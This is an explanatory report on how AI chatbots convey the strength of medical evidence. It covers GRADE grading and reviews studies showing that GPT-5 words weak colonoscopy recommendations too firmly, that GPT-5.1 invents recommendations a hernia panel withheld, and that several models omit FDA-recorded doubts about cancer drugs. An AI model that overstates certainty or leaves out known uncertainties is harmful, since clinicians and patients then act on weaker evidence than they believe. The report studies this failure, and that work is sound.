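# How AI clinical advice conveys the strength of evidence and unsettled medical questions

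## Evidence grades, guideline strength and unsettled questions in medicine

In a clinical practice guideline, a panel of experts, usually working for a medical society or a public body, advises clinicians on how to prevent, diagnose or treat a condition. Most panels also state how sure they are. They rate the studies behind each recommendation, mark some recommendations as firm and others as matters to discuss with the patient, and sometimes record that members dissented or that an ongoing trial could change a recommendation.

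Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now answer clinical questions, often by paraphrasing guidelines. A paraphrase can state the advice correctly but leave out the uncertainty. Developers also train these models partly on human judgements of which answers are better, and people may well prefer answers that sound confident. Readers can tell whether a model has omitted or overstated something only if they know what the guideline panels originally said.

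### Certainty of evidence

The most widely used framework for grading medical evidence and recommendations is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations), which more than 100 organisations have endorsed. *What is GRADE?* (BMJ Best Practice, 2017), by two of its developers, Reed Siemieniuk and Gordon Guyatt, describes the procedure. A panel first specifies the patients, the alternatives to compare and the outcomes that matter to those patients. For each outcome, it takes the best available estimate of the treatment's effect, ideally from a systematic review (a study that gathers and appraises all the research on a question). It then rates the certainty of evidence (called "quality of evidence" in older texts), meaning how confident one can be that the estimated effect is near the true one. The rating for a treatment can differ between outcomes, and the overall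 rating is usually the lowest among the outcomes critical to the decision.

Each of the four levels has its own standard phrasing for results. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of systematic reviews, lists the phrases in the right-hand column.

| Certainty | What the authors believe | How they word a result |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is similar to the estimate | The treatment "reduces" the risk |
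| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate | It "probably" reduces the risk |
| Low | The true effect might be markedly different | It "may" reduce the risk |
| Very low | The true effect is probably markedly different | The effects are "very uncertain" |

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, while evidence from observational studies, which don't assign treatment at random, starts with a low one because treated and untreated patients may have differed from the outset in ways that statistical adjustment cannot fully correct. Panels can then lower the rating by one or two levels for each of five reasons.

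Risk of bias covers flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies, such as letting the people who assess outcomes know who got the drug. Including a flawed trial does not automatically lower the rating. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, ask how much of the pooled result comes from flawed trials and whether their results differ from those of the sound trials. They cite a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia in which the flawed trials showed a 4.4-day reduction in hospital stay and the sound trials showed a 1.0-day reduction. The reviewers used only the sound trials and did not lower the rating.

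Inconsistency means that the studies' results differ too much. Indirectness means that the studies answer a related but different question, because their patients differ from those the guideline is for or because they measured a laboratory value instead of an outcome patients care about. Imprecision concerns the confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data. Certainty falls if a clinician would choose one treatment at the top of that range and another at the bottom.

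Publication bias is the hardest of the five to judge, because it concerns unpublished studies, which are usually unavailable. Guyatt and colleagues describe a case where investigators had access to such studies, among 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published and another 11 were published as if they were positive.

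Panels can also raise the rating of observational evidence. The BMJ Best Practice account lists three grounds for doing so: a very large effect, a dose-response gradient (more treatment, more effect), and leftover confounding that would have shrunk the effect. The 2025 Core GRADE series, a simplified version of the method, keeps only the large effect and the gradient. Under Core GRADE, panels can consider raising the rating one level for a relative risk above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels for one above 5 or below 0.2. Studies of sudden infant death found odds about 4.5 times as high in babies who slept on their fronts, which is enough to raise the rating one level. The gradient is easier to misread. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer in people who drank more coffee, but the cause was smoking, and heavy smokers also drank more coffee.

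Grading evidence takes judgement, and Siemieniuk and Guyatt accept that two people rating the same evidence might reasonably reach different conclusions. An AI answer that includes a grade such as "low certainty" therefore conveys the raters' opinion, though a disciplined one with published reasons.

### Strength of recommendation

GRADE panels judge the strength of a recommendation, meaning how firmly they advise acting on the evidence, separately from the certainty of that evidence. A strong recommendation implies that all or almost all informed patients would choose the option. A weak recommendation, also called conditional, suits many patients but not all. According to BMJ Best Practice, it is essential that doctor and patient decide together when a recommendation is weak, but the doctor does not usually need to lay out both options when it is strong.

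According to *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), panels weigh the certainty of the evidence alongside the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, and what patients value. They also consider cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity, mostly when the advice is for a whole population. A panel may therefore make a weak recommendation even when certainty is high. For example, trials can leave little doubt that a cancer drug prolongs life and is seriously toxic, but informed patients will still make different choices about taking it. When certainty is low, the recommendation should be weak "under all but special circumstances".

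GRADE allows a strong recommendation on weak evidence in five situations. Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, illustrate one with blastomycosis, a fungal infection that can spread through the body and kill. A guideline panel had to choose between amphotericin and itraconazole for patients with life-threatening disseminated infection. High-certainty evidence showed that amphotericin was more toxic, and only low-certainty evidence indicated that it might save more lives. The panel still made a strong recommendation for amphotericin because the patients were in danger of dying. The other four situations also involve an imbalance, such as an uncertain benefit set against a well-documented harm. *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a MAGICapp help page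 for guideline writers, suggests thinking of all five as cases where the panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved it wrong.

In practice, panels make many strong recommendations that fall outside the exceptions. Yao and colleagues found 504 recommendations based on low-certainty evidence in guidelines from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association. Panels had made 232 of them strong, but only 26 of those fitted one of the five situations. In American cancer guidelines, 122 of 404 such recommendations were strong, and 40 of those fitted. Some of the strong recommendations that didn't fit look harmless, such as the advice to calculate each patient's individual risk before a heart-valve procedure, which rests on expert opinion.

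*Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations* (Qureshi, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a newer and broader count, covered 7,582 recommendations from 23 US medical societies and reported that 73% of the 2,303 strong ones rested on evidence rated below strong. But that 73% includes 772 recommendations based on moderate evidence, which is a good basis for a strong recommendation under GRADE. Without those, the share is about 40%, half based on weak or very weak evidence and half on unrated evidence.

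Whether a strong recommendation based on low-certainty evidence is justified also depends on who is judging. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* analyzed eight national guidelines and found that 64% of their strong recommendations had low or very low certainty evidence behind them. The reviewers could match most of these to an accepted exception, but no panel had stated the exception in its guideline. A model cannot pass on a reason that the panel never wrote down, but it can report both the strength of the recommendation and the certainty of the evidence. When a strong recommendation rests on low-certainty evidence, either rating alone will mislead.

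### Wording and other scales

Guideline panels show the strength of a recommendation through its verb as well as its grade. In guidelines that follow GRADE, "we recommend" marks a strong recommendation and "we suggest" a weak one. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for England, tells clinicians to "offer" a treatment when the advice is strong and to "consider" it when the case is less clear. It reserves "must" for the few recommendations that reflect a legal duty or that would have extremely serious consequences if ignored, according to draft instructions to its committees (NICE, 2020).

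In a guideline, "suggest" and "recommend" have different meanings, although an editor might swap them for variety because they are near-synonyms in ordinary English. Replacing "suggest" with "recommend" can be enough to cause certainty inflation, which means stating a weak or poorly supported recommendation in firmer words than the original.

The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care, gives each service a letter grade. A and B mean that clinicians should provide the service, C that they should offer it selectively, D that they should not provide it, and I that the evidence is insufficient to say. The grade reflects both how large the net benefit is and how certain the panel is of it. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology grade the strength of a recommendation separately from the evidence for it. The class gives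 the strength (1 for strong, 2a for moderate, 2b for weak, 3 for no benefit or harm), and the level gives the evidence (A, B or C, with subdivisions). For example, choosing a tissue valve over a mechanical one "is reasonable" for a patient over 65 who needs a new aortic valve, which is a class 2a recommendation with level B evidence.

A reader learns very little from an answer that quotes "grade C" without naming the scale, because the letter means different things on different scales. The Task Force uses C for a weak recommendation about a service, while the Heart Association uses it for limited evidence, which may still support a class 1 recommendation, as with the valve-risk calculation above.

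### Medical reversals

Thigh-length compression stockings were once standard after a stroke, and national guidelines recommended them to prevent clots in the deep veins of the leg. In a 2009 trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not. Adverse events were more common with the stockings (5% versus 1%). This is a medical reversal, in which later, better trials show that an established practice is no better than what it replaced, or worse.

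To list such cases, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, read all 7,036 original articles published in *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. Of these, 3,017 reported randomised trials of a medical practice. The team excluded 1,373 trials of practices not yet in use outside research and 1,229 whose results were positive or inconclusive, which left 415 tentative reversals. They then looked for a systematic review on each and dropped the 19 that a review contradicted, leaving 396.

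The paper puts this at 13% of all the randomised trials. That total includes trials of new treatments, which could not have counted as reversals. The share is 24% among the 1,644 trials that tested an established practice.

Neither figure is the share of accepted medicine that is wrong, because the practices were not chosen at random. Researchers have more reason to run a trial of an established practice when they already doubt it, and the editors of three leading journals chose which trials to publish. The share also varies by field. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* did the same kind of count in cancer journals and found 64 reversals, or 4% of all randomised trials and 13% of those on established practices.

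Some entries are also less certain than the word "reversal" implies. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 and were inconclusive on 109, while the other 78 had no systematic review. The team generally counted a trial as negative if it failed to show a benefit, which is weaker than showing that there is none. The trial behind the entry on zopiclone, a sleeping pill, had 46 participants across three groups. The entry on yearly mammograms from age 40 rests on a trial in which the screened group had 17% fewer breast cancer deaths. The confidence interval ran from 34% fewer to 4% more, which a GRADE panel might well call imprecise.

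The catalogue supports the modest claim that practices in regular use, some backed by guidelines, have failed in trials hundreds of times. Herrera-Perez and colleagues did not record each practice's grade before the trials, so their list cannot show whether low-certainty advice is overturned more often than other advice. That would be a reasonable guess, since a low rating means that the true effect might differ markedly from the estimate.

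### Four things an answer could report

An AI system answering a clinical question could convey the certainty of the evidence, the strength of the recommendation, disagreement among experts, or its own confidence in its answer. These can diverge widely, for example on whether a child with acute gastroenteritis should take a probiotic.

*When probiotics guidelines differ* (Preidis, Szajewska and colleagues, 2026) compares two societies' advice. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made a conditional, or weak, recommendation against probiotics, with moderate certainty. ESPGHAN, the European society for children's digestive medicine, made a conditional recommendation for any of four probiotic treatments, with low certainty for two of them and very low certainty for the others. The societies therefore disagree about the direction of the recommendation but not its strength. ESPGHAN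 also made a strong recommendation against one combination of strains, with the same moderate certainty as the AGA's conditional recommendation.

Both panels used GRADE. ESPGHAN required at least two randomised trials of a given product. The AGA excluded trials in which participants knew what they were taking and gave more weight to North American evidence, which matters because the germs that cause gastroenteritis vary by region. Preidis and colleagues add that a clinician should do nearly the same thing whether a conditional recommendation is for or against a treatment, which is to explain the uncertainty and help the family decide. The statement "Probiotics are not recommended for children with gastroenteritis" gives the direction of the AGA's recommendation correctly but omits nearly all of this information.

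Model confidence, a model's estimate that its own answer is correct, is different from the grade of the evidence and can't substitute for it. A model might assign 99% confidence to the answer that the AGA advises against probiotics, and be right, while the benefit to the child remains uncertain. It might also assign low confidence to its answer about which strains ESPGHAN named, even though anyone can look that up.

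Besides conflict between two medical societies, disagreement can take the form of a minority position or an open trial. A minority position is a reasoned, published view of qualified experts who dissent from the main guideline. An open trial is a registered study, still running or unreported, whose result could change the advice.

In AI training, a preference rater is a person who compares model answers and marks the better one. A reward model learns from raters' choices to score answers, and its scores steer further training. A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. A rater who has not read the guideline cannot notice that "is recommended" has replaced "we suggest". A rubric can award points for keeping the weaker verb if its writer included that criterion.

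## GPT-5 restating European colonoscopy guidelines

Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, measured certainty inflation directly by asking GPT-5 a question matched to each of a set of guideline recommendations with published grades. They judged separately whether each answer gave the right advice and whether it stated that advice with the right firmness.

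The 59 recommendations came from four guidelines of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE), whose panels use GRADE. Twenty-nine concern the removal of polyps from the large bowel. Another 15 concern people with a family history of bowel cancer or with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer. The rest concern follow-up colonoscopy, 8 after polyp removal and 7 after cancer treatment. The panels made 44 of the recommendations strong and 15 weak, and rated the evidence for 18 of the 59 as low quality.

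Three of the authors wrote a short invented case to fit each recommendation. In the second half of December 2025, the team entered each case once into GPT-5 (version 5.2) through the ordinary web interface and asked for "the most appropriate management approach" based on current guidelines.

Three specialists in colorectal endoscopy marked every answer 0 or 1 for adherence and 0 or 1 for calibration, and the majority decided each mark. Adherence meant that the content agreed with the guideline. Calibration meant that the wording and tone suited both the strength of the recommendation and the certainty of the evidence. (Elsewhere in AI research, "calibration" usually means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right.) An answer failed on calibration if, for example, it told the doctor what they "should" or "must" do when the recommendation was weak. On this definition, an answer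 could presumably pass without mentioning a grade, as long as it sounded suitably tentative.

| Recommendations | Number | Right advice | Fitting wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59 | 91.5% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 44 | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| Weak | 15 | 93.3% | 33.3% |
| High- or moderate-quality evidence | 41 | 92.7% | 90.2% |
| Low-quality evidence | 18 | 88.9% | 44.4% |

GPT-5 gave the right advice for 14 of the 15 weak recommendations but worded only 5 of the 15 acceptably. An audit that checked only for agreement with the guidelines would have found a problem with only one of its answers.

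GPT-5's overall 74.6% agreement with the panel on recommendation strength means little by itself. Because 44 of the 59 recommendations were strong, a model that worded every answer firmly would have scored the same.

The published counts contain small errors that don't change the pattern. The passes add up to 43 by strength of recommendation and 45 by quality of evidence, but the stated total is 44. Maida and colleagues report that 31 of the 34 strong recommendations with better evidence passed, so subtraction gives the passes for the other combinations. If each error is a miscount of one, at most one of the eight weak recommendations with low-quality evidence passed, compared with five or six of the seven weak ones with better evidence. GPT-5 seems to have inflated mainly the recommendations that were both weak and based on low-quality evidence, though these groups are tiny.

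### One weak recommendation in three wordings

*Colorectal polypectomy and endoscopic mucosal resection* (2024), the ESGE guideline on polyp removal, covers pedunculated polyps, which hang from the bowel wall on a stalk that can bleed when cut. If the head is at least 2 cm across or the stalk at least 1 cm wide, the panel "suggests the use of dilute adrenaline injection and/or mechanical hemostasis" to prevent immediate bleeding. Mechanical hemostasis means closing off the stalk with a device such as a clip or loop. The panel rated the recommendation as weak and the evidence as low quality.

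Both of the restatements below are constructed examples, not answers from the study.

- **Inflated:** "Before removing a polyp of this size, you should inject dilute adrenaline or apply a clip or loop to prevent bleeding."
- **Faithful:** "ESGE suggests injecting dilute adrenaline, applying a clip or loop, or both, to prevent immediate bleeding. This is a weak recommendation based on low-quality evidence, so an endoscopist might reasonably do neither."

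Both versions describe the same action and would pass a check of adherence to the guideline. The guideline also strongly recommends removing pedunculated polyps with a hot snare (a heated wire loop), based on high-quality evidence. A doctor who read the inflated sentence next to this advice could not tell that the panel was sure about the hot snare and tentative about the other recommendation.

Other recommendations are harder to mark because their strength does not match the certainty of the evidence. *Endoscopic management of Lynch syndrome and of familial risk of colorectal cancer* (van Leerdam, Roos and colleagues, 2019) strongly recommends that people with Lynch syndrome who develop symptoms have an endoscopy before their next planned one, although the evidence is low quality. It only weakly recommends chromoendoscopy, which uses dye to make lesions easier to see, despite moderate-quality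 evidence. The word "should" suits the strength of the advice about symptoms but could overstate the evidence behind it. Maida and colleagues acknowledge that, because they gave one mark for both strength and certainty, they cannot tell which of them a failed answer overstated. By the same subtraction as before, seven or eight of the ten strong recommendations with low-quality evidence passed, so the raters seem mostly to have accepted firm wording where the panel had been firm.

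### Weaknesses in the design

The raters agreed almost perfectly on calibration (Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.91). But they knew each recommendation's grade while marking, because they needed it for the comparison. Someone who has just read that a recommendation is weak may be quicker to find "should" too strong, and three people who share that expectation will tend to agree. One rater, Marcello Maida, had also helped write the cases, and another, Lorenzo Fuccio, had co-written one of the four guidelines. A blinded test could show raters only the answers and ask them to guess whether the original recommendation was strong or weak. This would also be closer to the position of an ordinary reader, who sees the answer without the guideline.

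The question may have encouraged firm answers by asking for "the most appropriate" approach to a patient who, in each case, fitted the recommendation. Doctors also have to turn weak recommendations into decisions, so a firm answer about one patient is not always overstated. But something about that patient, such as their preferences, would need to support it, and the authors had deliberately kept the cases simple.

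The prompt also didn't say whose guidelines to use, and societies grade the same procedure differently. One example is endoscopic submucosal dissection (ESD), a technique for removing a large growth in one piece. According to the review *Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection for Colorectal Neoplasms*, a Japanese society and a US task force issued strong recommendations as early as 2020, while other Western societies were more cautious. ESGE's 2024 guideline makes only a weak recommendation for ESD as an alternative for removing large flat polyps. If GPT-5 endorsed ESD firmly, it might have been restating the Japanese or American advice accurately, but the raters would still have marked the answer as inflated.

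The samples are also small. The 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 58% for 5 passes out of 15, and about 73% to 94% for 38 out of 44. The gap between weak and strong recommendations is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which statements the guidelines contained, but its size is very uncertain. GPT-5 can also word its answer to the same question differently each time, and the team collected only one answer per case for each prompt.

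The study also did not score human summaries, so it can show that GPT-5 departs from the guidelines' wording but not that it does so more than a doctor would. Doctors who summarise guidelines may also overstate the strength of recommendations. *Defining Optimal Surveillance Intervals Following Post‐Colorectal Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection*, an article from a Boston endoscopy centre, states that ESGE "recommends" a colonoscopy 12 months after low-risk ESD. Two sentences later it adds that the recommendation is weak and based on low-quality evidence. The passage as a whole is accurate, but a colleague who repeated only the first sentence would make the advice sound stronger than it is.

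The central finding is still plausible. Knowing the grades might have made the raters harsher on weak recommendations, but only a large effect would explain the whole gap.

### Asking for graded wording

Maida and colleagues then resubmitted all 59 cases with a longer prompt, asking GPT-5 to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence, and to "calibrate the wording of your response" to match. The number of answers with appropriate wording rose from 44 to 56 (94.9%). The number with correct advice rose from 54 to 57, which could easily be chance. Since only three answers failed on wording, at least 12 of the 15 answers on weak recommendations must have passed, compared with about five before.

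GPT-5 can therefore match its wording to the strength of these guidelines' recommendations, but often does not unless asked. Alternatively, the second prompt may simply have made the model hedge more. The raters were supposed to fail answers that worded a strong recommendation too weakly, but the paper describes only overly firm answers in detail and does not count the two kinds of failure separately. If the raters were lenient about weak wording, hedging everything would also have scored well.

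The second prompt also told the model exactly what the raters were looking for, and the authors present the result only as a proof of concept. Such a prompt would help clinicians who already know to ask about grades, but those who don't are the most likely to be misled. The authors therefore also suggest product changes, such as building the instruction into clinical tools, giving the model the grades along with the guideline text, or showing the recommendation and the quality of evidence in separate fields.

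Graded wording is useful only if the grade is correct. GPT-5's results may not carry over to other models, because *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that the grades stated by 22 open-weight models (which anyone can download) did not reliably reflect the strength of the evidence.

A general request for evidence may add citations to GPT-5's answers without making them more tentative. Hung, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Framing and Evidence Requirement for AI-Generated Educational Responses in Dental Education*, asked GPT-5 about preparing tooth cavities for filling and added "Please cite peer-reviewed dental research" to half of the prompts. With the request, 19 of 20 answers included citations, compared with 5 of 20 without it. The team found no significant change in hedging or in how confident the answers sounded,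 though with only 40 answers they could have missed a modest effect.

GPT-5's default wording could be so firm for several reasons. Training on raters' preferences could have caused it, if the raters favoured confident answers. The model also learned from medical texts, some of which probably leave out the grades. Hidden instructions in the web interface or the question itself could also have had an effect. The improvement with the second prompt is no evidence for one cause over another, because a direct instruction might override any of them. Separating them would require comparing the same model before and after preference training, and Maida and colleagues tested only the finished product.

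### When the human panel made no recommendation

In the colonoscopy study, GPT-5 only had to repeat grades that a panel had already assigned. In *Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair*, Śmietański, Zamkowski and Tyszka (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to assign the grades itself. A parastomal hernia is a bulge beside a stoma, the surgical opening through which the bowel empties after some operations. The European Hernia Society had published a guideline on the condition in 2017. The researchers gave the model instructions on GRADE and 52 clinical papers chosen to match that guideline's references, then asked it the hernia panel's nine questions. For each question, the model had to rate the certainty of the evidence and make a strong recommendation, a weak one or none.

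Although it was told not to simply copy the guideline's conclusions, the model also had the 2017 guideline, so its frequent agreement with the panel proves little. The paper reports full or near-full agreement on six of the nine questions, but its table lists four as only partial.

The partial agreements are more informative. The panel found too little comparative evidence to recommend for or against leaving a hernia alone when it causes few symptoms. GPT-5.1 weakly recommended waiting, on the grounds that repaired hernias often recur and many hernias never cause trouble. The panel also declined to choose between laparoscopic and open surgery. GPT-5.1 weakly favoured laparoscopy for suitable patients because hospital stays were shorter and wound problems fewer.

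Declining to recommend is itself a position, and *S3 Guideline for the treatment of psoriasis vulgaris, adapted from EuroGuiDerm*, a German guideline that follows GRADE, has standard wording for it: "We cannot make a recommendation for or against". GPT-5.1's weak recommendations implied that most informed patients would choose the treatment, which the panel had declined to claim. In the colonoscopy study, the model restated existing advice too firmly, whereas here GPT-5.1 gave advice where there had been none, although at least for laparoscopy it described the evidence as low-certainty.

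GPT-5.1 gave much firmer advice on one type of mesh. It strongly recommended against laying cross-linked collagen mesh over the defect, because hernias had recurred very often in one long-term series of patients. The panel had made no recommendation for or against this repair. Śmietański and colleagues concede that a single series is arguably too little evidence for such a specific recommendation, but they also think the recommendation is defensible as caution about harm. GRADE's exceptions do cover well-documented harms, but a single series documents this harm only weakly.

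The 2017 panel is an imperfect standard because another panel might have made different recommendations from the same papers, just as two societies using GRADE gave opposite advice on probiotics for children. The researchers also ran the experiment only once, and they could not rule out that the model drew on its training data, which might include research published after 2017.

The hernia study still suggests that prompting has limits. The researchers told GPT-5.1 to follow GRADE and let it choose to make no recommendation, but it made recommendations where the panel had declined to. An instruction to match the wording to the grade works best when a panel has already published the grade.

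### Evidence from cardiology

No one appears to have repeated the colonoscopy study in another specialty or with a newer model. Its figures come from one version of GPT-5 in one month, and later models may word the same advice differently.

The nearest comparison comes from cardiology, though it measures accuracy rather than wording. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, tested GPT-5 and an older, smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, on recommendations from the American Heart Association. In the journal version of the study, GPT-4o-mini was right 94.0% of the time. Of its 158 errors, 115 involved class 2b (weak) recommendations, and 101 involved recommendations based on limited data or expert opinion. Only 3 involved recommendations with the highest level of evidence.

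The paper interprets this pattern as the model's uncertainty reflecting the ambiguity of the evidence. But a wrong answer does not express uncertainty or show a reader that the evidence is thin. The errors may not be inflation either, since the reported precision of 1.00 and recall of 0.94 suggest that GPT-4o-mini mostly erred by failing to endorse something the guideline supports. On weak recommendations, GPT-4o-mini seems to have endorsed too little, while GPT-5 in the colonoscopy study nearly always gave the right advice but usually worded it too firmly.

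## Whether chatbots report known weaknesses in cancer drug trials

A chatbot's answer can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead a reader by leaving out a known weakness in the evidence. A reader could at least question GPT-5's overly firm wording of weak colonoscopy recommendations, but an omission leaves nothing in the answer to question. Researchers can measure such omissions for cancer drugs because the FDA publishes the doubts its reviewers recorded about each new drug's trials.

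### What FDA reviewers record

Before the FDA approves a drug, agency reviewers often find questions about its benefits and harms that the trials cannot fully answer, for example because of the size or makeup of the study population, according to the managed-care journal AJMC (2025). Some of these uncertainties correspond to GRADE's reasons for lowering the certainty of evidence, such as indirectness and risk of bias.

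In *New cancer drug approvals*, Cherla, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) counted 213 uncertainties in the reviews of 52 cancer drugs approved from 2019 to 2022, or about four per drug. They classed half as important to the approval decision because the FDA had highlighted them in its Benefit-Risk Framework. They found 26% of all the uncertainties and 48% of the important ones reported in the drugs' labels, the prescribing information that the FDA approves for physicians.

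Those percentages imply that the labels included about 51 of the important uncertainties and only a few of the others. The FDA seems to have selected by importance, but it left out half of the uncertainties its own reviewers had highlighted. Avi Cherla, the lead author, told AJMC that it was unclear why the agency prioritizes adverse events over other uncertainties.

Doctors may not often read drug labels, but other sources they use index or incorporate the label's text. Language models were presumably trained on those sources too, so much of their training text about a drug may have left out some of the uncertainties.

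### What four models mentioned

*Communication of uncertainties about recent cancer drugs in large language models* (Cherla, Naci and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract, tested chatbots against the FDA reviews. It covered the ten cancer drugs approved from 2019 to 2022 on which Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, spent the most in 2022. FDA reviewers had recorded 38 uncertainties about these drugs' trials. For nine of the ten drugs, they doubted whether the results would generalise to patients unlike those in the trial. Other common uncertainties were bias in how researchers measured the outcome and single-arm trials, which have no comparison group.

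The team asked four models how well each drug works for its condition and whether there is any uncertainty about this. The table shows how many of the 38 uncertainties each model mentioned.

| Model | Asked how well the drug works | Asked what is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 (11%) | 8 (21%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 (8%) | 5 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 3 (8%) | 6 (16%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 (5%) | 5 (13%) |

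Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned two uncertainties in response to the first question, so its answers on at least eight of the ten drugs included none of the reviewers' doubts. The differences between the models are too small to rank them.

Asking about uncertainty doubled the average from three to six, which the abstract calls a marginal improvement. Even GPT-4 still missed 30 of the 38. Most models tended to list similar, non-specific uncertainties for every drug.

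In the colonoscopy study, by contrast, a longer prompt fixed most of the unsuitable wording. This may be because a model can soften its tone without new information but cannot name a trial's weaknesses without details of that trial. However, the colonoscopy study also used a much newer model, GPT-5, which might have done better on the cancer drugs than GPT-4 did.

The cancer drug test was demanding in some respects. Its first question didn't ask for weaknesses, and few people would expect a short answer to list four of them. It also counted every uncertainty equally, so if half of the 38 were important, as in the larger set of 52 drugs, a model that mentioned only the important ones would have scored 50%. But even if all four that GPT-4 mentioned were important, they would be only about a fifth of the important uncertainties, compared with 48% in the labels.

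A bigger problem is that the FDA reviews date from 2019 to 2022, and the researchers questioned the models later. New trials might have settled some of the doubts by then, and a model that left out a settled doubt would have lost a mark even though it was up to date. The abstract does not mention a check for this. Newer trials probably explain only some of the omissions, because a model that had kept up with each drug's trials should have given different uncertainties for different drugs.

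The FDA's list also reflects only one regulator's view. *Uncertainties about the benefit-risk balance of oncology medicines*, a study of European Medicines Agency assessments, found that most uncertainties concerned specific adverse events, the size of the effect, and safety and efficacy in patient subgroups. A model that raised a reasonable doubt from a European assessment would have received no credit for it unless the FDA's reviewers had recorded it too.

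The abstract doesn't break down results by type of uncertainty, so readers can't tell whether the models mentioned single-arm designs, which almost any description of a trial would include, more often than the less visible problems with outcome measurement. It also omits how many times the team asked each question and whether the models could search the web. A chatbot that can open the FDA's review while answering might do much better.

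### What a patient or doctor would miss

The abstract includes no drug names or quoted answers, so this example is invented. Suppose the FDA approves a pill for people with advanced lung cancer whose earlier treatment has failed. All 100 participants in the main trial took the pill, and tumours shrank in 40 of them. Few participants were over 75, and the doctors who read the scans knew what the patients were taking. The FDA can grant accelerated approval based on results like tumour shrinkage, which are reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, while further trials continue. It gave the lung cancer drug adagrasib this approval in 2022.

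The reviewers might record three uncertainties about the invented pill. The 40% is some evidence that the pill works, because tumours seldom shrink without treatment, but without a comparison group the trial cannot show whether patients live longer on it than on chemotherapy. The doctors reading the scans may have judged borderline cases generously, which would make the 40% too high. The results might also be worse in older or frailer patients.

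A chatbot could answer a question about the pill in any of these ways:

- **Omits the uncertainties:** "The FDA has approved this drug for your type of cancer. In its main trial, tumours shrank in 40% of patients."
- **Adds a general caution:** "The FDA has approved this drug for your type of cancer. In its main trial, tumours shrank in 40% of patients. Results vary from person to person, and researchers are still studying its long-term effects."
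- **Names the uncertainties:** "In its main trial, tumours shrank in 40% of patients, but the doctors judging this knew that everyone was taking the drug. There was no comparison group, so we don't know whether it helps people live longer than chemotherapy does. Few of the patients were over 75."

Each answer is accurate, but an 80-year-old choosing between the pill and chemotherapy could easily take the first to mean that the pill has been shown to work better. The general caution in the second applies to almost any new cancer drug, so it can't help the patient choose between two of them. Only the third gives the patient's doctor a reason to look for a newer trial with a comparison group, or an ongoing trial that might soon have results.

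### Why an omission is hard to notice

A reader needs a separate account of what an answer should have contained, because checking the answer sentence by sentence will not reveal an omission. For a new cancer drug, the fullest account is in the FDA's review documents. A careful doctor who checked the drug's label instead would find only about a quarter of the uncertainties.

People can also miss errors that appear in a chatbot's answer. *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information*, an early test of a single chatbot, found that about a third of the treatments the chatbot recommended departed at least partly from US cancer guidelines. The chatbot tended to mix wrong treatments in with correct ones, which made the wrong ones difficult even for experts to detect. Omissions should be harder still to spot, since the expert has to recall the missing fact unprompted.

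A cautious reader might ask the chatbot directly whether anything is uncertain. In the cancer drug study, answers to this question included only 16% of the uncertainties on average, along with some general cautions. Asking could be worse than not asking, because a reader who receives a list of uncertainties has some reason to think it is complete. The study did not test readers, however, so it cannot show how often such lists mislead people.

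Other omissions can be more immediately dangerous than a missing detail about a trial. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an article in *eClinicalMedicine*, describes a study of four chatbots in which some answers left out emergency precautions related to miscarriage, an omission that someone who doesn't know the warning signs can't detect.

### The BMJ Open audit

A widely reported audit, mainly about misinformation, also found that chatbots seldom add caveats. In *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, Tiller, Marcon and colleagues (2026) asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok 50 questions each in February 2025. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Half were closed, often with one correct answer, and half were open. Business Day's *Medical journal sounds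 warning about reliability of health information from AI chatbots* (2026) gives "Does red meat cause cancer?" as an example of a closed question and "What exercises are best for building endurance?" as an open one.

Two experts in each field rated the answers. An answer counted as problematic if a lay reader who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up with an ineffective treatment or be harmed. The experts rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. Answers to open questions were highly problematic much more often (40 of 125) than answers to closed questions (9 of 125).

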